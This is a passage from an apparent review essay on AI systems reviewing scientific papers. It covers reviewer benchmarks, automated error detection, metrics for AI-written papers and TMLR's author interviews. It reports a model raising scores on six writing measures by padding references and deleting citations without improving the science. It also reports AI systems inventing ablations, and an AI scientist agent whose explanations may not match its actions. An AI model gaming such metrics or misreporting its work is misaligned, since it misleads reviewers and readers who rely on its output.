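The AI reviewers found conceptual errors, such as an analysis that treated related measurements as independent and a study that had no separate data for validation. They had trouble more often with judging how much a fault mattered. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper because outsiders could not reproduce its analysis from the published material. The scientist agreed about the facts but called the comment irrelevant, because teams at CERN keep such details internally and nobody expects them in a paper.

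A reviewer who can't tell an unusual omission from a normal one will make the important objections hard to find among the others, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment had trouble with that kind of review. One could still defend the model's objection here, since a field's habits may be bad and an outsider who questions them might help the field.

Readers made some of the other false criticisms because they lost track of a long document's contents. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a paper on future air pollution in China had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, which underestimate fine particles there. The bias is real, but the paper's methods section described the correction and gave an equation for it.

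The 28 comments about code make it harder to compare reading a manuscript with auditing artifacts, because the AI reviewers could do both. About three quarters of the papers came with source code, which the models could open. In a paper on simulating electrons with neural networks, GPT-5.2 found that the formula in the text and the published algorithm described different calculations, and it used the code to show why the difference matters. The scientist was impressed and admitted to not checking code regularly because it takes so long. Nobody ran the same models without the code, so the study can't show how much their success depended on it.

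Kim and colleagues also built a benchmark from 78 papers to test newer models. It measures recall, the share of good human criticisms that a model also makes. GPT-5.4 reached 27% and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 39%. GPT-5.4's recall rose to 42% when it could make fifteen criticisms instead of five. Human reviewers also seldom repeat each other's criticisms, so low recall doesn't necessarily mean that a model reviews poorly.

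The benchmark's precision, the share of a model's criticisms that are good, is harder to trust because an AI judge rates them. The judge approved 89% of GPT-5.2's criticisms, but the scientists had found only 60% of them correct, highly significant and well supported. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 75% and 53%. The judge is probably too lenient, and it may be most lenient about significance, where the scientists agreed least.

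### Mistakes in published papers

Automated readers are more reliable on mistakes that have a definite right answer. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 search for such mistakes in 2,500 papers published at the conferences ICLR and NeurIPS or in the journal TMLR, then had the same model remove likely false alarms. The checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99% of the papers.

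| Where the mistake was | Share of the mistakes reported | Planted mistakes found |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics or formulas | 54.0% | 66.7% |
| Text | 31.4% | 55.9% |
| Tables or figures | 9.3% | 61.9% |
| Cross-references | 5.3% | 53.8% |

To test the checker, the researchers examined 316 of its reports by hand and confirmed 263, or 83%. They also planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, of which it found 60% on average. If those rates hold for the whole collection, the true number of mistakes per paper is about

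4.66 × 0.83 / 0.60 ≈ 6.4.

This is only a rough guide, since planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Most of the mistakes the checker found were small, but in roughly a quarter to a third of the papers, depending on the venue, at least one might affect the results or how readers interpret them.

An artifact audit would never encounter some of these mistakes. In one paper, a proof wrongly assumed that two graphs with the same summary must have the same end nodes. No program used that step, so no log could have exposed it. Another paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it was 0.3 million. The checker that caught this error had no search tool, so the right figure seems to have come from its training.

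Bianchi and colleagues instructed the checker not to comment on experimental design, novelty or writing, so it could not have reported a badly chosen benchmark or a circular measure even if it had detected one. The 54% is therefore not evidence that most errors in AI papers are mathematical. The figures show that a model can check a proof closely, which is useful for conceptual review but is a different skill.

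Readers need neither skill nor the logs to find some fidelity errors in a manuscript. Shah (2026), in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, lists 20 submissions to the ICLR 2027 conference and 10 preprints that contain unfilled blanks or text calling some results placeholders. One has a note under its tables that all the values are simulated and should be replaced with real ones. Shah notes that these errors don't establish whether AI was involved or whether anyone meant to deceive.

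### Broken connections in AI-written papers

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Science or Slop?*, tried to measure something closer to reasoning. They argue that each part of an AI-written paper can look plausible even when the parts don't connect properly. They took 390 AI-written papers, 143 from FARS and 247 from the Agents4Science conference, and paired each with a human-written paper that addressed the same problem and had been accepted by a leading venue. They scored every paper on six measures, each a share between 0 and 1. For example, a paper with ten sections, tables and figures in total gets 0.4 on the measure of cross-references if four of them go unmentioned in other sections.

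| Measure | What it counts | Pairs in which the AI paper scored worse |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-section references | Sections, tables and figures that no other section refers to | 90.5% |
| Figure exposition | Items in a diagram of the method that don't help to explain it | 80.9% |
| Citation isolation | Citations that the text doesn't group, compare or relate to other work | 79.3% |
| Evidence gap | Papers with a table of results but no concrete example | 76.4% |
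| Macro redundancy | Sentences that largely repeat an earlier section | 72.3% |
| Argument graph | Main claims in the introduction with nothing leading up to them | 58.6% |
| All six together | | 85.9% |

Guessing would score 50%, and ties count as half. For comparison, two AI reviewers that read the full text rated the AI-written paper lower in 68.5% and 61.5% of the pairs. They used small, old models, one with 8 billion parameters and the other with 32 billion, so the comparison shows little about what a current model could do. They also had a different task, which was to rate the papers' quality, and the benchmark counted a preference for the AI-written paper as a mistake even if that paper was better.

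The benchmark labels each paper by who wrote it, not by whether its conclusion is true. The program described earlier identified toxic compounds by looking them up in the database used to test it. A manuscript about it could mention its results table in every section, relate each citation to the others and show a few example compounds. It would then score close to zero on all six measures, even though the program's perfect accuracy would be worthless as evidence. A sound paper could score badly because it mentioned its second table only in the section containing it.

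The individual results fit this interpretation. Counting cross-references, which requires no understanding of the paper, works better alone than all six measures combined. The argument graph is the closest of the six to a test of whether the reasoning holds, and it does little better than chance.

The scores are somewhat related to quality. Oh and colleagues scored ICLR submissions and converted the scores into an estimated probability that AI had written each paper. The probability fell from 26% for papers that reviewers rated 2 to 12% for those they rated 9, and rejected papers scored worse than accepted ones in every year from 2017 to 2025. This pattern could arise because careless writing and careless research go together, or because reviewers dislike papers that are hard to follow. Oh and colleagues leave it to future work to examine how a study's question, methods and evidence support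 its conclusion.

### Polish without better science

The same researchers showed that a model can easily remove these signs without improving the paper. They told a model what the six measures were and where a draft did badly, then asked it to revise. The scores improved when it fixed the missing cross-references by filling the conclusion with mentions of three sections, three tables and two figures, most of which supported no particular claim. They also improved when it fixed a repeated sentence by deleting it along with four citations.

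A second method had another model check each change against the experiment's outputs and code, and undo any change they did not support. In the same conclusion, this method added only one reference, which supported the claim next to it by pointing to a table where the paper's method beat the baseline at every threshold from 32 upward. This revision method brought the papers closest to the human average. It is a better way to revise a paper, and it shows that the experiment's records can help improve the argument. But it doesn't change the experiments, so a paper with a badly chosen measure would still be wrong even if its argument were better connected.

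Evidence that good writing misleads reviewers is less direct. In an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2023), human reviewers read a mixture of real medical abstracts and ones that ChatGPT had written with invented results. They recognized 68% of the invented abstracts and took the rest for real. The texts were short and came from an early model, and the reviewers were looking for AI writing rather than errors.

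As described earlier, AI reviewers have overlooked the faulty logic that Dycke and Gurevych planted, and have rewarded the ablations that Miyai and colleagues' system invented. An invented ablation is a fidelity error, but the reviewer had asked for ablations to settle a conceptual doubt about why the method worked, and someone reading only the manuscript could think they had settled it. This is probably the clearest way an artifact audit helps conceptual review, because the reviewer can use it to check which of the paper's answers rest on experiments that were run.

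### Questioning the authors

A reviewer who doubts a manuscript can also question the people who submitted it. Nihar Shah, an editor-in-chief of TMLR, tried this in August 2026 with ten submissions that the journal was about to reject without review. According to TMLR's summary, most of the authors "could not answer basic or technical questions about their own work". Jiqizhixin's Chinese news report *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026) describes the trial in detail.

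One author withdrew their paper, one was too busy to talk and one missed the appointment, which left seven meetings. Shah asked about the problem, the notation and the claimed results, and then about particular formulas and design choices. Three authors could not answer even the basic questions, and one of them could not find where the paper supported several of the main results in its abstract. Three others could explain the general idea but struggled with the details.

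Only one paper's authors answered every question. Shah read that paper and found a major error in one of its main conclusions. The authors agreed, and they may resubmit if they correct the error or narrow the conclusion. The other nine papers may not be resubmitted. Questioning could not replace reading here, because authors who understood their work had still made a conceptual or technical mistake that only a careful reader caught.

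A conversation with an author can reveal problems that appear in neither the paper nor an incomplete log. While explaining an analysis, one author unintentionally described p-hacking, which means changing an analysis repeatedly until the result becomes statistically significant. A reader of the manuscript would see only the final analysis, and an auditor could detect the p-hacking from the record only if the author had kept the discarded attempts.

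The trial covered only papers that Shah already expected to reject, so its results can't be applied to submissions in general. It also took 20 to 25 hours. *greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, including Shah, 2026) presents an automated version. An AI model reads a manuscript and writes eight questions about it, and the author has 15 minutes to answer them under supervision. Some questions test background knowledge or whether the author can identify which version of a statement matches the paper. Others are close to what a conceptual reviewer would ask, such as why a design choice was appropriate or under what conditions the main finding would fail.

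In a test, 31 researchers each answered questions about one of their own papers and one unfamiliar paper. The AUC was 0.90, so a randomly chosen score on a person's own paper would be higher than a randomly chosen score on an unfamiliar one 90% of the time. Jiqizhixin reports that one participant had asked an AI to explain the unfamiliar paper beforehand and still scored 1.3 on it, compared with 51 on their own. The multiple-choice questions were nearly useless because people could search the PDF for the answers. Even at its best, the system misjudged about 20% of cases, so it might wrongly suspect one in five real authors.

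The score measures the author's understanding and is weak evidence of the paper's quality. Payan and colleagues state that passing does not establish that the work is correct, and that a knowledgeable author can still fabricate evidence. In one of their sample questions, the author must explain why a study presented its scenarios in a fixed order and how that choice limits what the results mean. An author who explained clearly that the order might have produced the whole effect would deserve a high mark, but the study would still be unsound. An editor would learn this only by reading the answer, so the answers may be more useful to reviewers than the scores.

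From January 2027, some submissions will go to full review only after their authors take this automated interview, according to TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026). All authors will also have to explain in a sentence or two how their paper fits into their wider research. This second requirement at least addresses why someone chose the question, though TMLR does not plan to enforce it strictly.

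When an AI scientist system has done the whole study, the person who submits it may be unable to give reasons for the choices made in it. Reviewers could question the agent, and it would probably answer fluently. But as Mo warned, its explanation may not match what it did, so reviewers would need the execution log to check it. They would still have to judge whether the reason was good.
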